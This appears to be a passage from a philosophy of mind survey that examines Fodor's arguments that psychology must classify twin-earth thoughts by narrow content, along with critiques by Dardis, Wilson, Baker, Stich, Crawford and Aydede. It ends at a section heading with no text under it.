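Dardis (2002), in *Individualism and the new logical connections argument*, concedes more to Fodor than Baker does. He agrees that conceptual connections prevent thoughts about water and thoughts about XYZ from being different causal powers with respect to the intentional properties of behaviour, such as what a request is for. But he argues that the same connections prevent these thoughts from being causal powers at all in that respect, and that the argument for individualism and narrow content is therefore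 unsound. He adds that Fodor's own version has "serious problems of overkill".

An example without twins shows the difficulty. Oscar wants water, his neighbour wants beer, and each asks for what he wants. It is a conceptual truth that thoughts that differ in this way lead to requests that differ in the same way, as it was with water and twin water. So Fodor's condition implies that leading to different requests does not make the difference between wanting water and wanting beer a difference in causal power. Yet "he asked for water because he wanted water" is the sort of explanation that Fodor hoped to save.

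Narrow content would have the same problem. Suppose psychologists decide that Oscar and his twin share a thought about "the clear liquid in the lakes around here", and describe both men as asking for the clear liquid in the lakes around here. The thought and the request are again connected by definition. If such a connection disqualifies broad content, it ought to disqualify narrow content too, so it gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

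Fodor's best reply uses his qualification that a property can fail to be a causal power in virtue of one effect and still be one in virtue of another. Oscar wants water and goes to the tap, while his neighbour wants beer and goes to the fridge. It is not a conceptual truth that people who want water go to taps, so the two wants can differ in causal power in virtue of where the men go. The twins both go to the tap, so their wants do not differ in this way. The reply works for this example, but a critic could press the older argument that Sayre-McCord describes. If someone wants water more than anything else, believes the tap is the only way to get it, and is able to get up, it may be partly a conceptual truth that he goes to the tap.

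Solubility raises a similar problem outside psychology. A sugar cube's solubility is a standard example of a causal power, but it is a conceptual truth that soluble things dissolve under suitable conditions. Taken at face value, Fodor's condition implies that being responsible for dissolving does not make solubility a causal power. He can reply that sugar has a molecular structure that makes it soluble, and that the link between this structure and dissolving is contingent. No such structure underlies the difference between the twins' thoughts, because the twins have the same structure throughout.

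Both replies seem right, but they don't depend on the conceptual connection between thought and behaviour. Requests for water and requests for beer are as closely tied to the thoughts behind them as requests for water and requests for twin water are. The cases differ because Oscar and his neighbour differ inside, while Oscar and his twin do not, as Fodor's opponents already knew. To conclude from this that the twins' thoughts have the same causal powers, Fodor needs the claim that causal powers depend only on what is inside, which was the disputed premise of his 1987 argument. This makes Dardis's objection more damaging than Baker's. Fodor can answer Baker by treating a winning answer like a request for Bush's favourite drink, though this somewhat weakens his treatment of planets. He can answer Dardis only by going back to the premise that the new argument was meant to make unnecessary.

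Step 3 also does not establish step 4 by itself. Even if broad content makes no difference to causal powers, psychology can classify states by narrow content only if narrow content can do what Fodor wants. Manfredi (1993) points out that Fodor wants classifying states by narrow content to match classifying them by causal powers, and also wants a state's narrow content, together with the thinker's context, to determine its broad content. Manfredi argues that neither of the two most plausible accounts of narrow content implicit in Fodor's work meets both requirements. Fodor could defend step 3 without an account that does, but Stich could also accept step 3 and conclude that psychology should do without content altogether.

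## Whether causal powers depend only on intrinsic properties

Both of Fodor's arguments depend on the premise that the twins' thoughts have the same causal powers because they are alike inside. A similar claim seems obvious for tools, since two exactly similar hammers will drive a nail equally well. Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, grants that the premise is true in one sense of "causal power", but argues that sciences don't sort things by causal powers in that sense, so Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow.

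Wilson's six-step version of the argument reaches much the same conclusion as the seven-step version, though in Wilson's version psychology sorts people's behaviour, as well as its mental causes, by causal powers. The two premises that matter here are premise 1, that sciences must sort the things and properties in their taxonomies by causal powers, and premise 4, that a thing's intrinsic physical properties determine its causal powers.

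The reasoning looks valid, but Wilson objects that premise 1 is plausible only if we use "causal powers" loosely, and premise 4 only if we use the term strictly.

### Two notions of causal power

Wilson's 1993 paper borrows an example from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. A key's size, shape and material let it open any lock of a certain pattern. This power is intrinsic, since the key can lose it only if something happens to the key, as when someone bends it. The key can also open a particular door, but that power is extrinsic because the key loses it when the homeowner changes the lock.

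Duplicates share their intrinsic powers but may differ in their extrinsic ones. Suppose Oscar's neighbour finds a key exactly like Oscar's, which fits Oscar's house but not the neighbour's. Only Oscar's key can open its owner's front door, so the keys differ in an extrinsic power. By Fodor's cross-context test, though, the two keys have the same powers, because either would open Oscar's door and neither would open the neighbour's. So the test seems to pick out intrinsic powers, which is presumably why being a planet does not pass it.

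On Wilson's restricted notion, a thing's causal powers are its intrinsic powers, and premise 4 is plausible, at least if we hold the laws of nature fixed. On his extended notion, they also include its extrinsic powers and other causal properties, some of which concern its history or its relations to other things. Premise 1 is then plausible, since sciences do classify things by such properties, but premise 4 is false, because duplicates can have different histories and different relations to other things.

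Wilson thinks that Fodor shifted from causal *properties* to causal *powers* when he first set out his view. Fodor began by remarking that a science has to distinguish things with different causal properties, but concluded that it sorts things by their causal powers. A thing's causal powers concern what it can bring about, while its causal properties may also concern what brought it about or what happened to it.

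Wilson illustrates the difference with the victims of the Hiroshima bombing. People belong to this group because of where they, or perhaps their parents, were at a certain time, and not because of anything they can do. Yet there are causal generalisations about them, such as generalisations about the cancers they later developed. The fact that a woman was in Hiroshima when the bomb fell can be a good explanation of her illness. So a classification can be causal, and useful in explanations, without sorting people by their causal powers.

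The bomb victims are more like the twins than planets are, because Oscar's thought differs from his twin's mainly in what Oscar has dealt with in the past. But the bomb damaged people's bodies, whereas Oscar's past has left nothing in him that his twin lacks. An exact duplicate of a survivor would have the same damaged cells even if the duplicate had never been near Japan. He would therefore run the same risk of cancer, and a doctor would treat both men alike.

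### Whether relational kinds are provisional

This suggests what is probably the individualist's best reply, which Wilson develops on their behalf. Researchers may start by grouping people according to where they were, because that is easy to find out. Later they discover that the people who fall ill have a mutation in a particular gene, or damage to certain cells. They can then regroup people by the mutation or the damage, which predicts illness better because some people who were in the city escaped harm. On this view, sciences use relational classifications only until they find the intrinsic properties that cause the effects they study.

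The standard example is weight, which differs between the Earth and the Moon although mass doesn't. In Newtonian mechanics an object's weight is W = *mg*, where *m* is its mass and *g* is the strength of gravity at its location. Physicists could therefore split weight into an intrinsic property and a relation to a nearby body. If every relational kind splits like this, broad content should split too, and psychology should keep the intrinsic part.

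The reply works for the survivors' cancers, but it changes the basis for premise 1. Fodor presented the premise as a consequence of the uncontroversial claim that science gives causal explanations. The premise now depends on a claim about what happens to relational classifications as sciences develop, which we can check only by looking at sciences.

Wilson's first example is planets. He thinks that if we take the star out of the concept, we lose the concept. This example may be weaker than he supposes. Newton's mechanics explains the Earth's path by the masses, distances and velocities of bodies, without using the word "planet". An individualist could say that this is the revision, and that astronomers still talk about planets much as shoppers still talk about weight. The Earth's distance from the Sun is still a relation, but it belongs to the circumstances the law is applied to, not to the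 kinds of thing the law is about.

Species are a harder case for the individualist. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a community of populations that breed with one another, are reproductively isolated from others and occupy a specific niche in nature. On this definition, two organisms could be alike down to their biochemistry and still belong to different species if they come from separate lineages that don't interbreed. Similarly, Egan says in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that if animals just like pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. It is also hard to see what intrinsic property could replace the relational one, since members of a species vary in their genes and anatomy.

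Biologists cite some relational properties as causes. Wilson's example is the generalisation that highly specialised species tend to die out in ecological catastrophes. A species is specialised if it has a limited range of ways to survive compared with its competitors, so being specialised is a relational property. Wilson uses the example to answer the possible objection that biologists explain how species arise but do not use facts about species to explain anything else.

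The philosopher Colin McGinn proposed a general way to split such properties. He argued that every causal transaction involves a power separable from the particular circumstances, which he called parameters. If a knife is sharp in New York on Halloween 1990, its sharpness is the power that lets it cut, and the place and date are only parameters. Being specialised would then consist of certain physical abilities together with an environment.

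Giant pandas and koalas illustrate Wilson's answer. Pandas live almost entirely on bamboo, and koalas on eucalyptus leaves. If we just list what each can digest, we miss what they have in common, which explains why a catastrophe threatens both. We keep that explanation if we say instead that both are inflexible in how they live. But Wilson points out that inflexibility is also relative to competitors. A species could stop being inflexible in the relevant sense, without any change in its members, if even more specialised rivals moved in around it.

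This explains why scientists want relational kinds, but the benefit comes from grouping together animals that differ inside, whereas Fodor's opponents need a taxonomy that *separates* individuals that are alike inside. Broad content does both. It usefully groups Oscar with a Frenchman who asks for "eau", but it also separates Oscar from his twin, which may not be useful at all. Still, psychologists never meet such twins, so separating them does no harm in practice. If the grouping is useful enough, psychologists may be able to accept the separation as a by-product.

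Wilson admits that he has no general argument against revising relational kinds. He suggests that an individualist could find out what made concepts like weight open to revision, and then show that psychological concepts have the same feature. That argument would be specific to psychology, and premise 1 was meant to make such an argument unnecessary. Without premise 1, the individualist has to explain why psychology should be an exception when so many other sciences use relational kinds.

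### Properties that affect causal powers

Fodor allowed classification by any relational property that *affects* causal powers, so that being a planet could count. Wilson reports Robert Stalnaker's objection that classifying things by what affects their powers is different from classifying them by their powers. A person's surroundings affect what she can do in many ways, so a psychology that could classify people by anything that affects their powers might well use broad content.

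Wilson also distinguishes two ways of affecting a thing's causal powers. A star affects what a planet can do through their present relation, while training or a drug affects what someone can do through her past. If Fodor lets a taxonomy include whatever affects powers in either way, duplicates may end up in different kinds, because they can differ in their present relations and their histories. If he includes only what changes a thing's intrinsic properties, training counts because of the changes it leaves behind, but being a planet doesn't, since the duplicate rock has the same intrinsic properties.

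Wilson finds the same wavering in the 1991 paper. There, Fodor cites having been inoculated for smallpox as a historical property that is a causal power. But a duplicate of an inoculated woman would be just as immune even if the duplicate had never been inoculated. So the two women have the same powers in the restricted sense, but only one has the property Fodor cites. Fodor must be using the extended notion here, although he needs the restricted one when he claims that his view preserves local supervenience.

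The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker defended a theory of properties that might seem to help Fodor. On this theory, a property is the property it is because of what it contributes to the causal powers of the things that have it. The theory is meant to exclude spurious properties such as being 12,000 miles from Melbourne. Living on a planet with H2O seems rather similar, so perhaps a serious science shouldn't classify thoughts by it.

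Wilson replies that two ideas make the theory attractive, but that a property can satisfy one without the other. The first is that a thing's genuine properties change only when the thing itself changes. Socrates became shorter than Theaetetus because Theaetetus grew, and this was no real change in Socrates. The second is that genuine properties have effects. Being unemployed, one of Wilson's examples, satisfies the second idea but not the first. A man may lose his job while he is asleep because his firm has gone bankrupt, and by the end of the month he can't pay his rent. If being unemployed isn't a genuine property, then social scientists use properties that aren't genuine. If it is, then some genuine properties don't supervene on what is inside a person, and individualism doesn't follow from the theory.

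### Baker's inconsistent triad

Baker presents a related difficulty as a contradiction among three claims that she finds in Fodor's writings:

- Necessarily, if two things differ in their causal powers, they differ in their local microstructure.
- Necessarily, if one thing is a planet and another isn't, they differ in their causal powers.
- It is possible for two things to have the same local microstructure although one is a planet and the other isn't.

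The first two claims together imply that a planet and a non-planet must differ in microstructure. The last claim is that they need not, so Fodor has to give up at least one of these claims.

Fodor can hardly deny that a planet could have a duplicate that isn't a planet. This follows from what he says about planets, and he himself remarks that being a planet could distinguish "molecularly identical chunks of rock".

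Fodor could deny that being a planet makes a difference to causal powers. This fits his cross-context test, but he must then accept one of two unwelcome conclusions. Either astronomers are wrong to treat planets as a kind, or sciences may use kinds that don't correspond to causal powers, in which case psychology may too.

Baker recommends giving up the claim that causal powers depend on local microstructure. Egan offers another reason to reject it as a general claim. Physicists presume that fundamental particles have no inner structure, so their powers can't depend on it. But without this claim, Fodor loses his reason for thinking that the twins' thoughts have the same causal powers. If two rocks with the same microstructure can have different powers, it is not clear why two brains can't.

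Fodor could reply that he uses "causal powers" in more than one sense. The three claims are consistent if the one about microstructure uses the restricted notion and the one about planets uses the extended notion, but this reply would concede Wilson's objection. When Baker put a slightly different version of the contradiction to him, Fodor replied by letter that he was not guilty of it, but he didn't say which claim he would reject.

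Fodor's best option is still to restrict the claim about microstructure to mental states and rely on the argument from mechanisms to explain why minds differ from rocks.

### From neural mechanisms to psychological kinds

Baker gives a version of that argument in terms of laws. Psychological laws are not basic laws of nature, so some mechanism must connect the condition each law mentions with its result. Suppose it is a law that thirsty people reach for what they take to be water. When Oscar is thirsty and sees a glass, a chain of events in his nerves and muscles leads him to reach for it. The only plausible mechanisms for psychological laws are neural, and neural properties supervene on local microstructure. Fodor concludes that psychological properties also supervene on local microstructure.

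Baker calls this a non sequitur and credits the point to Burge. Even if every chain of events that falls under a psychological law also falls under a neurological one, nothing follows about how psychology should classify those events, just as the fact that brain events cause behaviour implied nothing about how to classify behaviour. Neural events could implement every psychological law even if psychological kinds depended partly on the thinker's surroundings.

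Baker's example is a cash machine that gives her money from her bank account. In another setting, the same mechanism could hand her green slips of paper with numbers indicating which employees to lay off. The machine would be the same inside, but nobody would be withdrawing money.

Fodor could answer that an engineer would classify the two machines as the same kind, and that psychology is more like engineering than like banking. Perhaps it is, but he would need to argue for this from what psychologists do. He can't rely on the general principle that a mechanism fixes the nature of the process it carries out, because the cash machine example shows that this principle is false.

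Egan replies that Fodor's opponents don't need any "crazy" mechanisms, because they hold only that the liquid is relevant to how we classify the twins' thoughts. She quotes Burge, who says that "Causation is local" but that the way we classify things may take the environment into account. For example, the man who loses his job in his sleep becomes unemployed at midnight without anything travelling from the bankruptcy court to his bedroom.

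Fodor could accept this and point out that the man is as able as he ever was. He can still drive and type, and he will get up at the usual time unless somebody tells him the news. These are powers in the restricted sense, and the bankruptcy can't affect them without affecting him. But he has lost the extrinsic power to draw a salary from the firm, without any change inside him. So Fodor's claim that one thing can alter another's powers only by acting on it is true of restricted powers but false of extended ones. The argument from mechanisms has the same ambiguity as the argument it was supposed to support.

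Fodor therefore has a good case that twins' thoughts have the same restricted powers, and Wilson does not dispute that they do. But Fodor still lacks a reason to think that psychology must classify thoughts by those powers alone. Mental causation does not become a mystery if psychology classifies them differently. Egan argues that mental causation requires only that each particular mental event be physically realised in the brain, so that there is a route from it to the behaviour. It does not require every psychological kind to match a neural one.

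If the critics hold that the liquid in the lakes matters only to how we classify Oscar's thought, they can't also say that it gives the thought any extra influence over his arm or tongue. They have to say instead that broad content is important for explaining what people do in their surroundings, such as buying things and asking for them.

### Mechanisms outside the head

In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) follows Burge and Ron McClamrock in his answer to Fodor. He accepts that causal powers need physical mechanisms but denies that the mechanisms behind a mental state's powers are all in the head.

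In Lalor's example, a man called Theo wants to buy charcoal briquettes in bulk for his grill. Theo doesn't know that they are compressed coal dust, and he may not be able to recognise one. He can still get some by looking up a dealer in the telephone directory, because the dealer knows what they are. If his community used the word for something made of a different substance, the same movements would have brought him that substance. On Lalor's view, Theo's want has the power to get him briquettes partly because of the directory and the dealer. They act on Theo, and he on them, in ordinary physical ways, so there is no action at a distance.

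A friend who knows that Theo wants briquettes can predict that he will come home with them, whether he telephones, drives round the shops or asks a neighbour. But the content of his want may not determine that result. Suppose he has just moved, without realising it, to the community that uses the word differently. On Burge's view he still wants briquettes, but the local dealer sells him the other substance. His want has the same content but has lost its supposed power to get him briquettes. What Theo brings home depends on the dealers around him, and his friend can reliably predict it from his want only because people usually live among dealers who speak their language.

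Lalor can respond with McClamrock's principle that "sameness of causal powers is relative to a way of taxonomizing a system". Baker's two machines have the same powers when described as pieces of engineering but different powers when described as bank terminals, because only one can reduce an account's balance. Similarly, a state of Theo's brain is the same neural state wherever he goes, but it counts as a want for briquettes only given certain facts about his surroundings. When we ask whether two people's states have the same powers, we first have to specify whether we are describing the states neurally or by their content.

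If this is right, there is no single answer to whether Oscar's thought and his twin's have the same powers. A neuroscientist can truly say that they do, and a psychologist who describes the thoughts by their broad content may be able to say that they don't. Fodor can't object that the psychologist has left out the mechanism, but he can still ask whether psychologists have any reason to describe thoughts at that level, and McClamrock's principle doesn't provide a reason.

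### From some relational properties to all

The argument from mechanisms was also Fodor's best defence against Crawford's complaint that he infers local supervenience from a few cases. Fodor's cross-context and no-conceptual-connection tests bear only on the properties in Putnam's and Burge's stories. To establish local supervenience, he would have to show that no relational property of a mental state could pass the tests. Crawford doubts that Fodor could show this without assuming local supervenience.

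Crawford is right about the logic, but his example of Roxanne, the Elvis admirer, is weaker. If the Elvis lookalike had been absent, she wouldn't have asked for an autograph, but she would also have seen something else, so her brain would have been different. Fodor can say that her thoughts would have had different powers because of that internal difference. To test local supervenience, we need a duplicate of Roxanne who is hallucinating Elvis, and this duplicate behaves just as she does. Crawford replies that Roxanne would not have hallucinated if the man had been absent. That shows that her request depended on the man, but not that she and the duplicate differ in their powers.

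Crawford's rough law about thirst is a better example because it is about drinking. Two thirsty men could be exactly alike inside while one looks at a glass of water and the other hallucinates one. Both reach out, but only the first drinks. If psychology has laws about drinking as well as reaching, then a man's relation to the liquid in front of him can affect what those laws predict, even when the men are alike inside. It still doesn't matter to the prediction whether the liquid is H2O or XYZ.

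Crawford also warns Fodor's critics against the opposite mistake of inferring that *broad content* affects causal powers from the fact that biology, geology and even parts of psychology don't respect local supervenience. He complains that Burge offers many good examples of other relational properties but never argues directly that broad content affects causal powers. Crawford rejects local supervenience and still puts Oscar and his twin in the same psychological kind, because his law about thirst covers them both. If being covered by the same law is enough to make people psychologically alike, psychology can classify the twins together without finding a narrow content they share.

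## Whether twins must share a narrow content

Even if Fodor was right that psychology must put Oscar and his twin in the same states, it doesn't follow that those states share a content. Psychology can class two people together as having the same knee-jerk reflex, although a reflex represents nothing. But Fodor wanted psychology to classify states by what they represent, so he had to find something other than broad content for the twins to share.

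### A function from contexts to contents

Stich reports that Fodor first describes narrow content as what remains of a thought's broad content once we take away the contribution of the thinker's surroundings. But Fodor warns against taking this subtraction literally and prefers to call narrow content a mathematical function. Just as squaring takes 3 to 9 and 4 to 16, a narrow content takes each context to a broad content. The twins' thoughts have the same narrow content because each thought would have had the other's broad content in the other's context.

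| Thought, in the thinker's own words | Broad content in Earth's context | Broad content in Twin Earth's context |
|---|---|---|
| "Water is wet" | H2O is wet | XYZ is wet |
| "Pots are made of aluminum" | Pots are made of aluminium | Pots are made of molybdenum |

Each row is one function, and the twins share both. The two functions differ, so thoughts about water and thoughts about pots have different narrow contents.

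The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a thinker's context includes the environment in which he acquired the concept, as well as his present location. Fodor's view therefore avoids Burge's objection to treating "water" like "here".

Because a narrow content is a function, it has no truth condition until a context is supplied. Suppose XYZ fills Lake Superior, and Oscar and his twin each think "Lake Superior is full of water". The twin's thought is true and Oscar's is false, so the narrow content they share is neither. Fodor accepted this, writing that "narrow contents aren't semantically evaluable", though elsewhere he allowed that they are evaluable relative to a context. Stich had argued in 1978 that whatever duplicates share has no truth value and therefore isn't a belief. Fodor wrote that he was in effect "prepared to give Stich everything except what he wants", conceding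 that what duplicates share has no truth value.

It is also hard to say what the twins both think. They don't both think that water is wet, because Oscar's twin has no thoughts about water, and they don't both think that XYZ is wet. English words have broad contents, so no English sentence seems to express the narrow content the twins share, and it looks "radically inexpressible". Fodor replied that we can "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence instead of using it, as when we talk about the narrow content that goes with the words "Water is wet".

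Stich thinks Fodor could have said more, and offers him a notation. Someone believes that [water is wet], in brackets, if he believes that water is wet or is a duplicate of someone who does. Both twins have the bracketed belief, and psychologists could write laws about it. Oddly, a person can have two bracketed beliefs where we would expect one. Suppose two duplicates named Sam live in different provinces, one where pots are made of aluminium and one where they are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum". Each Sam believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminium] and that [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich finds this harmless because the brackets widen both categories, which may then overlap.

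A more serious objection in the encyclopedia is that beliefs with the same broad content always get the same bracketed content. Oscar and an expert chemist who both believe that water is wet would share a bracketed content, however differently they think about water. Loar's Paul, who doesn't realise that "arthrite" is French for arthritis, would have two beliefs with the same bracketed content, and we could not explain why only one of them leads him to take aspirin. Fodor's functions distinguish the two beliefs, because the beliefs would have different broad contents in a context where the French word meant something else. But any function from contexts to contents, however arbitrary, counts as a narrow content in Fodor's sense, and knowing which function someone's thought fits doesn't tell us how his mind makes it fit.

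Robert Stalnaker had devised, for another purpose, a way to get truth conditions out of such a function. Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks that it contains water. For each context he might be in, we ask whether his thought would be true in the world that the context belongs to:

- If he grew up with XYZ and the beaker holds XYZ, it is true.
- If he grew up with H2O and the beaker holds H2O, it is true.
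- If he grew up with H2O and the beaker holds sulphuric acid, it is false.

Together, these verdicts make up what Stalnaker calls a diagonal proposition, which is roughly that the beaker contains the same stuff as the lakes Oscar grew up with. Oscar can believe this without knowing any chemistry. His twin can believe the corresponding proposition, which can be true or false.

To construct the diagonal proposition, though, we must decide which possible thoughts count as Oscar's thought in another context. Ned Block and Stalnaker argue that every obvious answer fails. If we require only the same mental words, whatever they mean, we must include worlds where those words mean that dogs have fur. If we require the same broad content, we exclude Oscar's twin. Requiring the same narrow content gives the right results, but we can do that only if we already know the narrow content we are trying to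 find.

### Stich's fat syntax

Stich's main objection to narrow content is that psychology would have little use for it. He assumes, as Fodor does, that the mind is a "syntax-driven machine" whose workings respond only to the form of its states. A theorist assigns syntactic forms to brain states by matching them with sentence-like objects, so that the causal relations among the states mirror the formal relations among the objects. A brain state therefore doesn't have a syntactic form in the way that ink on a page has a shape. For example, the states matched with "if it rains, the game is off" and "it is raining" might tend to produce the state matched with "the game is off".

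Stich distinguishes two standards for when two mental states have the same syntactic form. The skinny standard requires them to interact with other mental states in the same way. The fat standard, which he prefers, also requires them to have the same causal links with stimuli and behaviour. Twins share their fat syntax because it supervenes on physiology, so psychology could classify twins together by fat syntax without mentioning content.

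Stich argues that fat syntax and narrow content don't always sort people in the same way, which would prevent Fodor from treating them as two descriptions of one scheme. His example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If someone she trusted told her that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it, and so would Stich. Their beliefs would have the same broad content, and therefore the same bracketed content. But Stich could also have acquired his belief by seeing or hearing the cat, so the two beliefs have different possible causes and differ in fat syntax. People who reason well and people who reason badly can differ even in skinny syntax while believing the same things. Stich concludes that many true generalisations about how thinking works need finer categories than narrow content provides.

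Kenneth Taylor pointed out to Stich that this result depends on the brackets. On Fodor's official account, Keller's belief and Stich's might have different narrow contents, because there might be some context in which their broad contents would differ. Stich answered that he had no idea what it would be for him to be in Keller's context, and asked whether he would need her disabilities or her whole biography. He added that a function fine enough to separate the two would probably separate everyone except duplicates. This is a good reply, but fat syntax has a similar problem. A short-sighted man and a sharp-eyed one don't acquire beliefs about cats in quite the same circumstances. Stich requires only that the patterns be basically the same, so someone has to decide how much difference to allow.

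Fodor can also say that coarse categories are sometimes the useful ones. People who are afraid of cats and believe there is one in the room tend to leave, whether they saw it or only heard about it. According to Rey's *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, Fodor had long held that a special science may group together things that a lower-level science separates. If so, the mind's syntactic workings don't rule out further laws about content.

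Stich has a second objection, which this answer doesn't address. He thinks competent speakers will attribute a belief to someone in one setting and deny that the person has it in another. If broad content is that unstable, so is narrow content, because Fodor builds narrow content from broad content. Fodor had required that a psychology of belief and desire posit states that are semantically evaluable, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of common sense, but Stich grants only that the states have causal powers.

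### Crawford's laws

Crawford groups the twins together without using either narrow content or syntax. The law about thirst that he offers against Fodor is the second of two rough laws that work in sequence:

1. If someone sees a liquid that looks like water, he comes to believe that it is called "water".
2. If someone is thirsty, wants not to be, and believes that a liquid is called "water", he drinks it.

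Between them, the laws predict that a thirsty person will drink what looks like water, whether it is H2O or XYZ.

François Recanati argued that psychological laws must apply to the whole species, so they can't depend on any particular environment, and psychology therefore needs narrow states. Crawford's laws are a counterexample if they are even roughly right. They hold in both environments, yet the first refers to how a liquid looks to someone, which is a relation between the person and the liquid. Fodor conceded that a psychology that classified attitudes by their relations would be "no more in need of a narrow notion of content than commonsense is".

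Crawford still relies on some shared content, because his second law mentions a belief about what a liquid is called, and both twins have that belief. But its content need not be narrow. A content is narrow only if every possible duplicate of the thinker shares it, including a brain in a vat that has never had any contact with a speaker or a liquid. It is doubtful that such a brain believes anything about what liquids are called. Oscar and his twin can share the belief because their planets are so similar, down to the sound of the liquid's name. So psychologists might need a content that these twins share without needing one that all possible duplicates share.

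The laws work best for things in plain view. Someone who digs a well in a dry field sees no liquid, and we explain the digging by what he thinks is under the ground. Crawford could write another law about people who believe that the stuff called "water" lies below them, but that law would rely less on appearances and more on the content of the belief.

Other philosophers think that psychology needs narrow states even if it also describes people's relations to their surroundings. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that psychologists can classify explanatory states narrowly even when they use environmental terms to describe what those states explain. Carruthers holds that the case for narrow content in psychology is strong and the case for broad content weak, although broad content is fine for some everyday purposes. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue against narrow content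 in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). Someone could accept their conclusion and still put Oscar and his twin in the same psychological kind, as Crawford does.

### Fodor's change of view

Fodor gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), where he argued that broad content is enough for psychology. By then he held an informational theory of content, on which a mental symbol means whatever it varies with by law. Very roughly, a symbol means *dog* if dogs would cause it to occur. Content is then a relation between the head and the world, whereas the computations that produce behaviour depend only on what is in the head. This raises the question of why content and computation should reliably correspond.

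Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that, for Fodor, internal states and broad contents need only go together reliably. Similarly, looking like a dollar bill and being one usually go together because the police stop counterfeiters, and an occasional forgery doesn't make the connection unreliable. In a twin case, the same internal state goes with two different contents. If such cases are rare and unsystematic, psychologists can state their laws in terms of broad content and treat the twins as exceptions.

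Fodor had two reasons for thinking that twin cases are rare. The first is that Putnam's case cannot occur, because the laws of nature don't allow a liquid like XYZ. The second, which Aydede (1997) quotes in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, covers cases that nature does allow, such as jade. Fodor admits that a psychology of broad content would miss generalisations that one of narrow content could capture, but he says of these cases that "it is reasonable to treat them as accidents" and to regard the missed generalisations as spurious. Brook and Stainton attribute to him the stronger claim that twin cases do not occur in our world or in any with similar laws. His claim about jade is weaker, and has to be, because jadeite and nephrite both exist.

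Brook and Stainton find it curious that Fodor compares his solution to the police but never identifies anything that does the police's job. He instead explains why twin cases need no policing. This explanation is enough for XYZ if the laws of nature rule XYZ out. But nothing prevents two communities from using one word for slightly different things, as in Burge's arthritis story, and such differences hardly look like accidents. Fodor suggested that when people defer to experts in using a concept, the experts are part of the mechanism connecting a thinker's symbol with the world. Aydede thinks this suggestion is ultimately untenable.

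"Spurious" also seems the wrong word for the generalisations that broad content misses. Crawford's laws give the right answer about what Oscar would do with a harmless lookalike, so they don't describe a coincidence. Fodor would have done better to say that psychologists who miss these generalisations lose very little, since they rarely meet anyone for whom the difference matters.

### Aydede's two tribes

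Aydede argues that Fodor's new broad content is very nearly the same as his old narrow content. He imagines two tribes who live in different parts of a wood and cannot travel between them. One tribe has only H2O and the other only XYZ, which Aydede supposes to be possible, and neither tribe knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Smith, in the first tribe, has a twin in the second, and each would apply his mental symbol for water to either liquid.

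On Fodor's theory, a symbol's meaning depends on what *would* cause it to occur. This is how he explains thoughts about unicorns, which have never caused anything. But XYZ would cause Smith's symbol to occur just as H2O does, so the symbol should mean "H2O or XYZ", and so should his twin's. The theory therefore seems to give the twins the same broad content.

Fodor tried two ways of avoiding this result. The first was to count only the things that a thinker "really could" meet, which excludes XYZ for Smith because he can't cross the wood. But this also excludes unicorns, since nobody really could meet one. It is also unclear whether XYZ counts if only a taboo keeps the tribe from using a mountain pass, or if Smith's descendants will be able to make the journey.

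The other was to say that Smith's readiness to apply the symbol to XYZ depends on his readiness to apply it to H2O, and not the other way round, since in worlds where he can distinguish the liquids, he applies it only to H2O. Aydede replies that in those worlds Smith has presumably learned some chemistry and has new dispositions. His symbol's current meaning depends on his current dispositions, and he is now disposed to apply it to both liquids alike.

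If Aydede is right, the twins share a content that depends mostly on dispositions inside their heads. The old function had H2O as its value for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth, and the new content joins these values with "or". It isn't quite equivalent to the function, because "H2O or XYZ" doesn't specify which liquid goes with which planet. The new content also makes Oscar's thought true when he points at a pool on Twin Earth and thinks "This is water", a thought Fodor counted as false in 1987.

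Fodor told Aydede that he meant to develop the first of his two answers, using laws that hold only locally, but he declined to say which possibilities count. Aydede came to think that there may be no single right choice, and illustrated this with an example from Fred Dretske. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that point them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere this takes them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets carry information about magnetic north if we consider what they would do anywhere on Earth, and also about where the oxygen-free water is if we consider only northern waters. Aydede suggests that we can similarly say Smith's thoughts are about H2O or XYZ when we want to explain his behaviour, and about H2O when we want to know how he gets around in his own surroundings.

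### What Fodor withdrew

None of Fodor's reasons for changing his mind implies that the twins' thoughts differ in their causal powers, or that the liquid in the lakes could affect those powers without affecting the twins' nerves. If the laws of nature exclude XYZ, his 1987 argument is no weaker, but Putnam's twins are no longer a practical problem for psychology. On that reasoning, Fodor gave up only the claim that psychology needs the argument's conclusion.

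Fodor concedes more in his remarks about jade. Suppose two people's thoughts about jade differ in broad content although nothing relevant differs inside them. A psychology of broad content puts their thoughts in different kinds, but if the 1987 argument is sound, psychology must not do this. To keep both positions, Fodor must weaken a premise, most obviously the one about scientific classification. The premise would then be that sciences mostly classify things by their causal powers, which fits the word "characteristically" in his original statement. But the argument would no longer show that psychology must classify any particular pair of twins together.

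If Aydede is right about informational content, Fodor didn't need to withdraw anything. The twins would share a broad content, and psychologists could use it to classify them together. But to accept this, Fodor would have to give up the view that Oscar and his twin think about different liquids, which was why he had needed narrow content.

According to Rey, Fodor kept trying to explain away the appearance of narrow content until his last book. One of his main strategies was to distinguish a concept's content from its mode of presentation, the internal, sentence-like form in which a person thinks of something. Oedipus had two modes of presentation for one woman, as Jocasta and as his mother, which explains why he married her without believing he was marrying his mother. Twins would share their modes of presentation, since these are internal, but a mode of presentation is a piece of syntax,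 not a kind of content. Fodor had therefore come close to Stich's account of what twins have in common, although he still thought that the laws of psychology are about content and that syntax is only the means by which they operate.

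## Two networks with identical weights in different environments

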